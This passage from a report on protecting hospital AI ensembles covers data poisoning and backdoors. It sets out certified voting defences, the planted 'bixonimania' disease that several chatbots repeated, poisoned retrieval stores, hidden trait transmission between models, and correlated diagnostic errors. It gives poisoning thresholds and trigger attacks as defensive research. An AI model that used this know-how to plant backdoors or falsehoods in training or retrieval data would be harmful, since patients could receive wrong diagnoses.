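Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preference data into 20 parts and trained an ensemble on it. Even with a run-off vote, only about the first eight tokens on average were stable against a single change, and about one token against nine changes. Eight tokens are too few for most sentences in a radiology report. Validity lasted longer, as the ensemble could rule out a harmful answer for an average of 20 to 25 tokens against one change and 8 to 9 against nine.

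They got much larger certificates with an ensemble of 500 members trained to choose the right software tool for a request. Each member learned from its own 100 of the 50,000 training examples. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble call another tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the underlying model without this training. A tool call is a choice from a fixed list, so the result may carry over better to picking a diagnosis code than to writing a report.

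### Why ensembles do better in tests than in proofs

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked their 20-member ensembles by manipulating 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. They measured how much more often the subject came up than in a model trained on clean data. The table gives the range over four subjects, at the more random of two settings for generating text.

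| Base model | Attack success, single model | Attack success, 20-member ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 15.7% to 48.9% | 0% to 5.7% |
| Gemma2-2B | 3.3% to 13.3% | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 11.9% to 40.5% | 0.2% to 2.9% |

The ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons across both settings, though no certificate guaranteed that it would. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that majority-vote defences assume the poison is a small share of the training data. An ensemble of 20 can certify an answer against at most nine changed records. Here the attacker had manipulated a tenth of the data, so every member had learned from poisoned examples.

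One reason for the gap is that the proof assumes the worst case, in which changing a single record in a member's part of the data corrupts that member. Real attacks usually need many records to corrupt a model. If about 250 poisoned documents can corrupt a language model of any size, as the Souly experiments suggest, an attacker whose documents were spread evenly over 20 parts would need about 5,000 to corrupt all 20 models.

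Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, found the same effect in image models and named it poisoning overfitting. When they shrank a training set but kept the percentage of poison the same, the attack became less successful. A model trained with only a few poisoned images in its data can memorise them without learning the general rule that the trigger indicates a certain answer, so the trigger has no effect on a new image.

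They tested this on 1.28 million small photographs, with a trigger that was either a single black pixel or a large black square. With 1,281 poisoned images, the single-pixel attack succeeded 67.4% of the time against one model and 0.35% against an ensemble of 16. With the same number of poisoned images, the large-square attack succeeded 99.5% of the time against one model and 99.0% against the ensemble. Each member of the ensemble had received about 80 poisoned images, which was plenty for learning the easier, more conspicuous trigger. The extra protection therefore depends on the attack, so a hospital can't rely on it as it can on a certificate.

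Some of the improvement may also come from shorter training, because members that train less learn less of everything, including the poison. In Ghitu and Wicker's test, the single model trained for 5,000 steps and each member for only 250, which kept total computing equal. The test didn't include a single model trained for only 250 steps, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the voting.

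### One hospital, one vote

DPA would be a poor choice for a group of hospitals that pooled their records. If an insider at one hospital added 250 images to the pool, the hash would scatter them across nearly every part. With 20 parts, each model would train on about 12 of the images, and no certificate would apply.

Dividing the data by hospital would be better. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) describes a system of this kind for organisations that want to build a model together without showing each other their data. Each data owner trains a model on its own records and keeps some records back for testing. The owners send their encrypted models and test records to a group of servers, which drop any model that does badly on the combined test set. The remaining models vote on each new case.

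The certificate works as before, except that k now counts owners instead of records. If 20 hospitals' models vote 15 to 5, the answer is safe even if an attacker controls the entire archives of four hospitals, no matter how many images the attacker adds to them.

Chaudhari and colleagues compared SafeNet with a model trained on pooled data, in a test with 20 data owners and simple models that told the digit 1 from the digit 7. When one owner's data contained a backdoor, the attack succeeded every time against the pooled model. It never succeeded against SafeNet, even when nine owners' data was poisoned. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 99% for both systems.

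SafeNet was weaker when the attacker chose images that were already hard for the models to classify. In a test with 10 data owners and pictures of clothing, one poisoned owner could still cause 32% of these images to be misclassified, compared with 100% for the pooled model. The honest members already disagreed about these images, so a few corrupted votes could change the result. In a hospital, patients whose scans are hard to read would likewise be the least protected.

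There is also a formula for how many poisoned owners the ensemble as a whole can tolerate. If m owners take part and each honest model errs on at most a share p of cases, SafeNet classifies new cases correctly with high probability as long as the number of poisoned owners is no more than

m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p))

For 20 hospitals, the formula gives a limit of eight poisoned archives if the honest models err on 10% of cases and five if they err on 30%. It assumes that the honest models' errors are independent, and any correlation between them lowers the real limit.

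Separate hospitals suit this scheme because privacy law already makes them reluctant to pool records. But they should count as separate owners only if an attacker would have to attack each one separately. Three hospitals that share an image archive should have one vote between them. If all 20 hospitals use the same labelling software, someone who breaks into the software company could corrupt all 20 votes. The fake patients in the MEDLEY scenario could also corrupt several votes by visiting clinics that belong to different hospitals.

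SafeNet's accuracy filter also passes backdoored models, because they do well on ordinary test records. It might reject a model from a children's hospital because the patients there differ from those at other hospitals, although that model may be the only good one for children. SafeNet's accuracy fell as the owners' data became less alike, and real hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and diagnostic habits.

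The hospitals could accept a diagnosis only if at least 17 of the 20 models agree, rather than a simple majority, and send every other case to a clinician. If no more than three honest models are wrong about a patient, an attacker would have to poison at least 14 hospitals to get a false diagnosis accepted. However, an attacker who poisoned four hospitals could force a review of any case they chose, and could disrupt the service by overloading the clinicians without directly causing a misdiagnosis.

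None of this has much support from medical data. A brief search found no experiment that tested an ensemble as a defence against poisoning in medical classifiers. Chaudhari and colleagues used images of digits, handwriting, clothing and everyday objects, and a table of people's incomes. An experiment on medical data should be feasible, for example with one chest X-ray model per hospital and a backdoor in one hospital's images. It would show whether the unpoisoned models agree often enough to outvote the poisoned one, which is hard to predict from results on non-medical data.

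### Smaller parts make weaker models

Dividing the data reduces accuracy because each member learns from less of it. Wang and Feizi measured the loss on their photographs, which belonged to 1,000 categories. A single model named the right category 52.5% of the time, an ensemble of three 35.9%, and an ensemble of 16 only 18.3%. The loss was much smaller when the right category just had to be among the 100 best guesses. The single model succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the ensemble of 16. By analogy, an ensemble might still separate normal from abnormal scans fairly well when it can no longer tell one rare tumour from another.

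The Lethal Dose Conjecture gives a reason to think that no cleverer design would avoid this loss. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that if even the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to get a case right, then a training set of N examples can tolerate at most about

c × N / n

poisoned ones, where c is a constant. The intuition is that once one record in every n is poisoned, a sample just large enough to learn the task will contain about one poisoned record on average. The authors proved the conjecture for several simplified problems, including one in which each category forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. If it holds in general, DPA with the most efficient learning method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

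For a rare disease, n is large because each member needs many records to see enough patients with the disease. Suppose a hospital has an archive of 100,000 X-rays, and a member needs 50 examples of a disease to learn to recognise it. If 10% of the X-rays show the disease, each member needs 500 images, so the hospital can train 200 members and a unanimous vote withstands 99 changes. If only 0.2% show it, each member needs 25,000 images, so the hospital can train only four members and even a unanimous vote withstands only one change.

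So the patients whose disease is hardest to diagnose also get the weakest guarantee, even though the archive as a whole may look well protected. A hospital that chose the number of parts by average accuracy could easily miss this, because rare diseases hardly affect the average. Wang and Feizi suggest training one model on a small fraction of the data to see how many parts the task allows. It would make sense for a hospital to do this separately for each disease that matters.

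The conjecture also suggests that ensembles could withstand more poisoning if their members used learning methods that need fewer examples. The researchers who proposed it trained DPA's members on automatically altered copies of the images as well as the originals. At similar accuracy, this roughly doubled the number of changes that DPA could withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on a set of German traffic signs.

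### Running costs and the shared base

Training many small models need not take longer than training one large one. In Wang and Feizi's tests, 16 slimmed-down members took 2.9 hours to train in total, and the single model took 5.3 hours. Using an ensemble takes longer, however, because every member has to process every case. The 16 members took almost six times as long as the single model to classify the same images. Ghitu and Wicker's 500 members took 150 seconds to answer one request on a single graphics processor, while the underlying model took 0.3 seconds. With enough processors, the members could run at the same time, but the hospital would have to pay for the extra processors.

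A shared pretrained base reduces the computation needed to run the members and helps them learn from few records. The hospitals start from the same large model, trained on public data, and each adjusts only the last layers to its own patients, so the base processes each scan only once. Chaudhari and colleagues tried this with 10 owners on CIFAR-10 and found that the ensemble's extra running time was too small to measure. Its accuracy was 62.8%, close to the 65% they got by training on all the data together. Its guaranteed accuracy was 51.9% with one poisoned owner and 39.8% with two.

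However, the certificate covers only the records that the hospitals add. SafeNet's guarantee assumes that nobody has tampered with the base model. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates for preference data have the same limit, because all 20 members of each ensemble started from one pretrained model. Many hospitals would struggle without a base model, especially for rare diseases, where it may be the only way to train a useful member on a few dozen cases.

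If someone has poisoned the shared base, all 20 members may report the same malignant tumour as benign. A 20 to 0 vote gives the highest certificate possible for an ensemble of that size. The certificate is correct, because changing nine of the hospitals' own records would not alter the answer, but it does not protect the patient from the wrong diagnosis. Models without a shared base could fail in the same way if they all learned from the same tampered public source.

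## The invented disease bixonimania: when all the models draw on the same source

In 2024 and 2025, chatbots sold under four brands presented a disease called bixonimania as real. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, had invented it. She had put a few pages on the public web, without breaking into any of the companies. Anyone who checked one chatbot's answer against another's could have taken their agreement for confirmation.

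### The experiment

Osmanovic Thunström got the idea for bixonimania from teaching. In the Scientific American podcast interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that few of her students knew where language models get their information. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. She wanted to follow a falsehood from the web into the models' answers, so she made up a word, gave it mild symptoms (sore eyes and pink eyelids, supposedly caused by blue light from screens) and consulted physicians and patients about how to keep the experiment harmless.

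Her team published two blog posts and then two preprints, papers posted online without peer review. Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues' *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 26 April, describes an image model that supposedly detects the disease with 92% accuracy, and puts the disease's prevalence at 1 in 90,000. *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 6 May, reports a trial in which blue light turned people's eyelids pinker. The lead author of both, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, doesn't exist, and the name translates roughly as "lying loser".

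The team left plenty of other clues:

- The results section of the first preprint contains the remark that "this entire paper is made up".
- The trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals", some with skin types Q to Z. The real scale has six types, numbered I to VI.
- The money came from the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery", and the first preprint thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise.
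- The "blue" light in both papers has a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. This one may have been an accident.

Neither abstract states outright that the disease is invented, though. That may have mattered, because a search tool often passes only a short excerpt of a page to the model.

### What the chatbots answered

Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats some of the April 2024 chatbot answers from his report. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini gave excessive exposure to blue light as the cause, and OpenAI's ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms fitted. According to La Nación (2026), the AI search engine Perplexity answered that the disease might affect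 one person in 90,000, which is the figure in the first preprint, so this answer traces back to the planted text.

The four chatbots provided fewer than four independent opinions. Copilot and ChatGPT drew on the same web pages, and they also shared a base model, since Copilot ran on OpenAI's models at the time.

Some of the questions used the word "bixonimania", which made a false answer fairly easy to get because only the planted pages contained the word. When Osmanovic Thunström described just the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. An ensemble that compared each model's first choice would have handled this patient correctly. MEDLEY's rule would have done worse. It counts how many models name a diagnosis anywhere in their lists, so bixonimania would rank as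 a primary finding even if every model put it last.

The disease also appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in northern India. Its discussion section describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light. None of the patients had pink eyelids, and the colours recorded were brown, brownish black and bluish grey.

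Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the models more likely to treat the disease as real. Restricting a hospital's models to peer-reviewed papers would not have prevented the problem, because it would have excluded both preprints but admitted the paper containing the citation.

The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. On 10 April, Preprints.org withdrew Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024), a preprint full of jokes that had been online for 23 months. The site gave "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason.

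After the *Nature* report, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. This is weak evidence that they have become better at judging sources, because a web search for "bixonimania" now returns articles about the hoax.

### Training data or live search?

A chatbot can repeat a planted claim because the claim was in its training data or because it found the claim in a web search just before answering. The two cases look alike to someone who sees only the answer. Osmanovic Thunström mentions both as weaknesses of commercial chatbots.

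Live search is a much more likely explanation than training for the answers of April 2024. The first preprint appeared in the last week of that month, and the blog posts had been online for only a few weeks. Developers need months to train and test a large model, so the models in use that April had almost certainly finished their main training before the word existed. By 2025, newer models could have learned the word in training as well.

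The difference matters to a hospital. If the falsehood comes from search, switching off web access or deleting the page removes it. If it is in the weights, it stays until someone retrains the model, even if the original page is gone. Researchers could have told the two apart by asking each model the same questions with web access on and off, and by including an older model whose weights were frozen before March 2024. None of the published accounts describes such a comparison.

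They also give no count of how many questions the team asked or how often the chatbots answered that they did not recognise the disease, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. An invented word is also unusually easy to plant because no clean text contradicts it, as with the trigger phrases in the Souly experiments.

### One poisoned document store, five models

Hospitals that switch off web search often give their models a private document store instead. In retrieval-augmented generation, a tool searches this store for material that resembles the current case and gives it to the model along with the question. For a chest X-ray, this might be a similar image from the archive and the radiologist's report on it. Retrieval usually improves the answers, but it also means that five models from five companies can all depend on the same store.

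Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured the effect of tampering with such a store. They added 40 entries with plausible but wrong reports, less than 1% of the total, and tested four general models and one medical model with the poisoned store. The table gives scores on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from the MIMIC collection, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The ranges cover two search tools.

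| Model | No documents | Clean store | Poisoned store | Only cases where the search returned a poisoned report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.0 | 37.8 | 30.8 to 36.8 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 73.2 | 63.5 to 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 22.7 | 40.6 | 29.6 to 33.8 | 21.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.0 | 41.3 | 24.5 to 28.7 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-Med | 66.0 | 65.9 | 51.3 to 55.4 | 23.3 |

All five models got worse, and when the search returned a poisoned report, none did better than it had with no documents. Those cases may have been harder than average, so the poison may not account for the whole drop in the last column. Performance fell by an average of 8.78% across all the tasks, which included writing reports and classifying tissue samples. Three simple filters for suspicious entries made little difference to how often the search returned them.

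Yang and colleagues tested each model separately and did not measure whether the models gave the same wrong answers. They probably often would, for two reasons. First, the search tool picks documents by comparing images before any model receives the case, so if all five models shared a document store and a search tool, they would receive the poisoned report for the same patients. Second, two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question must have given the same answer.

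However, the models would not all be wrong every time. GPT-5's score of 50 means it still answered about three out of four exposed questions correctly, so the models would have visibly disagreed on some of these cases. A hospital could make disagreement more likely by having one member of the ensemble answer without documents. Judging by the table, this member would be less accurate on most cases, but tampering with the document store couldn't affect it.

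### Other sources that models share

A document store is at least easy to notice, because the hospital has to install it. Other shared sources are harder to see from the outside:

- Web text. Developers who have never met can train on the same crawl or on the same public collections, such as The Pile. Each company filters the text in its own way, which might remove a planted page from one model and leave it in another.
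- Base models. Products from several vendors can be adaptations of one foundation model, as in the supply-chain scenario that the MEDLEY team describes.
- Distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs. It is cheaper than paying people to write examples. If the first model has learned a falsehood, its answers carry the falsehood into the second model's training set, even when the second company never touched the poisoned data.
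- Clinical records. The software that drafts a hospital's notes, the tool that predicts sepsis and the chatbot that suggests diagnoses may all read the same patient record. A false entry reaches all of them, however separately their makers trained them. An error by the note-taking software can spread in the same way.

Choosing models from different providers is therefore a poor way to get separate sources, and a buyer would have to ask each company which base model it uses and whether it distilled its model from another.

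### Traits that pass from model to model

Distillation can pass on traits even when the first model's outputs don't visibly contain them. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that mentioned the animal, they trained a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student picked up the teacher's preference. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

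The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same base model, and generally not when their bases differed. This is probably because the numbers carry faint traces of how the teacher's weights had moved away from the base. Learning to imitate the numbers would move a student's weights in a similar direction if it started from the same base.

Choosing members with different bases would probably protect a hospital against some hidden traits but not others. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) reports hidden effects that persisted across architectures. These effects came from selecting particular examples from ordinary preference data rather than having a teacher model write new ones.

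A different architecture gives very little protection against an openly stated falsehood. Any model that can learn facts from text can also learn false ones, and any model that follows the documents it receives can be misled by a poisoned document. The chatbots in the bixonimania episode and the five models that Yang and colleagues tested differed in design, but the falsehoods still affected their outputs.

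An animal preference is also very different from a misdiagnosis. Nobody appears to have shown that a specific clinical error, such as calling a certain tumour benign, can pass between models through unrelated data.

### Training on what several teachers agree about

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, developed a defence for developers who get training data from several suppliers and don't know which of them to trust. They assume that the developer can tell which examples came from which supplier, and that more suppliers teach the useful skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour. The method has three steps:

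1. Train a separate teacher on each supplier's data, starting every time from the same base model.
2. Have the teachers jointly write new answers to all the training questions, one token at a time, using a rule that favours what they agree on.
3. Train a fresh copy of the base model on the new answers.

The rule in the second step does most of the work. Suppose the base model gives a certain word a probability of 10%, a poisoned teacher raises this to 60%, and a clean teacher leaves it at 10%. Averaging the teachers would give 35%, so much of the poison would survive. Narang and colleagues instead take the lowest probability that any teacher gives:

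s(v) = min over i of πᵢ(v)

Here πᵢ(v) is the probability that teacher i gives to word v. The poisoned teacher's word stays at 10%. The program then rescales all the word scores so they add up to one. In a second version of the rule, the new answers differ from the base model's only where all the teachers moved in the same direction, and only by the smallest of their changes.

To test this against subliminal learning, the team combined two kinds of training data. One taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and the other consisted of number sequences from models with a hidden preference for pandas or eagles. The final model still ended 86% of its answers with a joke, and its excess preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points.

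A more practical test used four teachers. All of them learned to recognise what a user's request was about, and up to three also learned from examples of bad medical advice. The final model recognised requests correctly about 87% of the time, compared with 66% for the base model. It gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of its medical answers, even when three of the four teachers had learned from the bad examples. These bad-advice rates come from only 80 medical answers for each mix of teachers. The teachers given bad examples also all had the same ones, so the test didn't show how well the method works when suppliers are wrong independently of each other.

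If all the teachers must agree, the final model loses anything useful that one supplier forgot to teach. Narang and colleagues therefore also tried requiring the support of only three teachers out of four. Under this rule, the number of bad medical answers out of 80 rose from 1 with one bad teacher to 13 with two and 36 with three. The result with two bad teachers is a warning, because two should not have been enough to meet the requirement.

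According to the paper, agreement "measures support, not correctness", and one attacker who poses as several suppliers can manufacture it. Bixonimania would have passed if every supplier had collected text that mentioned it. A poisoned base model would also get through, because all the teachers start from it and the second version of the rule goes back to the base model's behaviour whenever they disagree.

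The method produces a single model, so a hospital doesn't have to run a whole ensemble on every patient. But with only one model, any poison that survived the training would no longer produce a disagreement for a clinician to review.

### What a shared source does to the odds

Suppose that 250 poisoned documents are enough to corrupt any one model, as in the Souly experiments. To win a majority vote among five models, an attacker has to corrupt three of them. This takes 3 × 250 = 750 documents if the models learn from separate data, but only 250 if they all learn from the same data.

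The extra documents are easy to produce, so the bigger difference is whether the hospital sees a disagreement. The two clean models still disagree with the others if the models use separate data, but none disagree if they all share the same data. If only three of the five models share a source, 250 documents win the vote, but the other two models still disagree, and a rule that sends every disagreement to a clinician would catch the error.

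A similar calculation works for risks. Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of being compromised, and that compromised models give the same wrong answer. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are compromised is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. Now suppose that half of each model's risk comes from one shared event, such as the poisoning of a dataset they all use. This event has a probability of 5% and compromises all three. If it doesn't happen, each model still has some risk r of its own. For the total to remain 10%, 0.05 + 0.95r must equal 0.10, so r is about 5.3%. The majority is then wrong with probability

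0.05 + 0.95 × (3r² × (1 − r) + r³) ≈ 0.058

or 5.8%. The table adds two more cases, and the last column shows how often all three models fail together, leaving no disagreement to see.

| Part of each model's 10% risk that is shared | Majority compromised | All three compromised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| One tenth | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If half of the risk is shared, the majority is still wrong less often than a single model, which would be compromised 10% of the time. Silent failures grow much faster, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, and make up about 87% of the cases in which the majority is wrong. Even if only a tenth of the risk is shared, silent failures become about 11 times as common, while the majority's error rate barely changes.

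Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help much. Increasing the number to five cuts the chance of a compromised majority from 2.8% to 0.9% if the risks are independent, but only from 5.8% to 5.1% if half the risk is shared. In that case, no number of extra models can bring it below 5%.

Replacing one of the three models with one that doesn't use the shared source works better, provided the hospital reviews disagreements. If the replacement also has a 10% risk of being compromised, independent of the other two, the chance that all three are compromised drops from 5.0% to 0.5%. The chance of a compromised majority rises slightly, from 5.8% to 6.2%, because the two models that still share a source can outvote the separate one. The change therefore wouldn't help a hospital that followed the majority, but it would cut silent failures to about a tenth if every disagreement went to a clinician.

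## The RadSaFE-200 experiment: do different clinical models make the same mistakes?

Models that have no common source can still make the same mistakes, because some cases are hard for all of them. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions side by side and using the majority result. This method relies on separately written programs failing on different inputs.

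### Separate authors, same mistakes

In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a large test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and every version had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began.

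The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1%. But in 1,255 cases, at least two versions failed. Judging by the paper's test statistic, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed. The shared faults that the researchers analysed involved versions from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them.

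One of these faults was in a check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The problem made this mistake easy, and the two programmers made it without copying from each other.

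The experiment probably overstates how many failures would have gone unnoticed. Each program produced 241 results per case, and an error in any of them counted as a failure. Two versions that failed on the same case could therefore have produced different wrong results, which a comparison would have caught.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why separate teams are not enough. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose version would fail on input x. If two versions come from randomly chosen programmers, the probability that both fail is

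P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty varies from one input to another. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so only then do the versions fail independently. Keeping the programmers apart does nothing to the second term. It would shrink only if different versions found different inputs hard, for example because their authors used very different methods.

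The same formula applies to diagnostic models. The three clean models in the earlier example each erred on 5% of cases. With every scan equally hard, they were all wrong on 1 case in 8,000 and disagreed on about 14%. Suppose instead that 90% of scans are so easy that no model gets them wrong, and that each model errs on half of the remaining 10%. Each model still errs on 5% of cases overall, but all three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.5³ = 1.25% of cases, or 1 in 80, and they disagree on only 7.5%. The hospital therefore sees about half as many disagreements, and 100 times as many errors go unflagged because all three models make them.

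### Two hundred radiology questions

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, measured such silent errors in radiology. Their test, RadSaFE-200, has 200 multiple-choice questions in text form, each with four or five answers. A radiologist marked the wrong answers that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. Choosing one of these is a high-risk error. A second radiologist labelled the whole set without knowing the first one's labels.

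The team tested 34 language models from seven families (a family is one developer's series of related models, such as Alibaba's Qwen). Given only the questions, the models answered 73.5% correctly on average and made a high-risk error on 12.0%.

The researchers also formed four majority-vote ensembles of three models each. One ensemble contained three sizes of Qwen, and the other three combined models from different families. In one condition, the models received only the question. In another, every model also received the same text, which a search tool had retrieved from the radiology reference site Radiopaedia. In the table, a unanimous error (a synchronized failure) means that all three models chose the same wrong answer.

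| Ensemble | Accuracy, question only | Unanimous errors, question only | Accuracy, retrieved text | Unanimous errors, retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family: Qwen3 in three sizes | 80.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 5.5% |
| Mid-sized: Qwen3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small | 86.5% | 4.5% | 86.0% | 5.5% |
| Large: Llama 3.3, Mistral Large, DeepSeek-R1 | 85.5% | 7.0% | 87.0% | 9.0% |
| Mixed sizes: Llama 3, Qwen3, Mistral Large | 80.0% | 4.5% | 86.5% | 6.0% |

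The unanimous errors of the mixed-size ensemble follow from the averages that Wind and colleagues report for all four.

These rates are well above chance. If three models each erred on 26.5% of the questions, the average in the study, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only 1.9% of the questions (0.265³), and they would pick the same wrong answer even less often.

Mixing model families had no consistent effect on unanimous errors. When the models saw only the question, the Qwen ensemble had the most unanimous errors, at 15 of the 200 questions, but the large mixed ensemble had 14. When the models also saw the retrieved text, the Qwen ensemble had 11 and the large mixed ensemble had 18. Differences of a few questions could easily be chance, and the ensembles also differ in how good their members are, so the experiment can't settle whether mixing families helps.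 It does show that models from three developers can agree on a wrong answer about as often as three models from one developer.

The table also shows that the rule for combining answers affects how many errors a clinician would review. When the models are given only the question, a hospital that followed the majority would get between 13.5% and 20% of the answers wrong. If it sent every disagreement to a clinician, between about half and three quarters of those errors would be reviewed, and only the unanimous ones would be missed. For the large models with retrieved text, less than a third would be reviewed, since 18 of their 26 errors were unanimous.

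That ensemble became more accurate with the retrieved text, but its unanimous errors rose from 14 to 18. All three models received the same text, so a misleading passage could have led them to the same wrong answer. However, the Qwen ensemble's unanimous errors fell, so shared text doesn't always increase them.

A third condition helped much more. It gave the models a short explanation that clinicians had written to support the correct answer, plus one distracting sentence. The ensembles' accuracy rose to between 94% and 95.5%, and unanimous errors in the first three ensembles in the table fell to between 1.5% and 2%. No hospital could do this in practice, because the clinicians knew the answers when they wrote the explanations. The result does suggest that many shared mistakes come from missing knowledge, which a good reference text could supply. But the models would then all rely on the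 same text, which would give an attacker a single document to tamper with.

Averaged over the four ensembles and three conditions, majority voting was also less accurate than the ensemble's best member and made more high-risk errors. It did better than the average of all 34 models, but that is an easier standard because most of the ensembles' members were fairly strong.

### Why confidence doesn't reveal the errors

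A hospital might try to catch unanimous errors by checking how confident the models were. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by asking a model the same question repeatedly, usually 20 times, and calculating how consistent its answers were. A score of 100% means the answer never varied.

When the models received only the question, their average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. Any confidence threshold that caught most of the errors would also flag many correct answers. The gap was wider when the models received the clinicians' explanations without the distracting sentence (98.5% against 85.4%), but there were far fewer errors to catch. It was narrowest (96.8% against 93.0%) with a search system that broke each question into steps and wrote an evidence report. This system was more accurate than ordinary retrieval (78.1% against 76.0%), but it also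 had a higher rate of confident, dangerous errors (8.0% against 5.7%).

In a test of eight models, asking each model the same question repeatedly and taking its most common answer changed accuracy and high-risk error by less than one percentage point in each condition. This would be expected if models err because they lack a fact, since asking again doesn't supply it.

The measure would be even less useful against a backdoor. A model that has learned to report "benign" when a trigger appears may do so every time, which would give it a perfect confidence score.

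### Fifteen questions with almost half the harm

The dangerous mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. When given only the question, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. On the worst one, about a child's brain scan, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose an answer labelled high-risk.

The published counts add up to about 816 high-risk errors, and 374 of them (about 46%) came from those 15 questions, which make up 7.5% of the set. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula measures this unevenness. If every question had been equally hard, two randomly chosen models would both have made a high-risk error on about 1.4% of the questions. The counts imply a rate of at least 4.4%, about three times as high.

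A hospital could use this concentration by running all its models on old cases with known outcomes and looking for the kinds of cases on which the models fail together. A clinician could then review all new cases of those kinds, even when the models agree, which would also catch some poisoned cases that an ensemble lets through. But 15 questions are too few to show which kinds of cases to review. A different set of 200 questions would have had different worst questions, and the hospital's own patients would differ again.

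### How often two models accept the same false claim

Error rates and error correlation together determine how often two models are wrong at the same time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this to pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. They call it false agreement when both models accept the same false claim. If model 1 accepts a share p₁ of false claims, model 2 accepts a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

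FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

For example, two models might read scans from 1,000 patients who all have a tumour, so the false claim is "this scan is clear". One model misses 10% of the tumours and the other misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss the tumour in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of patients, or five people. With ρ = 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 2.0%, so both miss about 25. In the worst case, the less accurate model misses every tumour that the better one misses, so both miss 50. The correlation is then only about 0.69, because two models with different error rates can't err on exactly the same cases.

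The better model misses 50 tumours in all three situations. Disagreement with the other model exposes 45 of them if the errors are independent, about 25 at ρ = 0.3 and none in the worst case. A hospital that knew only the two error rates couldn't tell which situation it was in.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for pairs of models from a set of 15 in five families, using general rather than medical questions. They read each model's verdict from its text output and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. The table shows their results for two types of probe.

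| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
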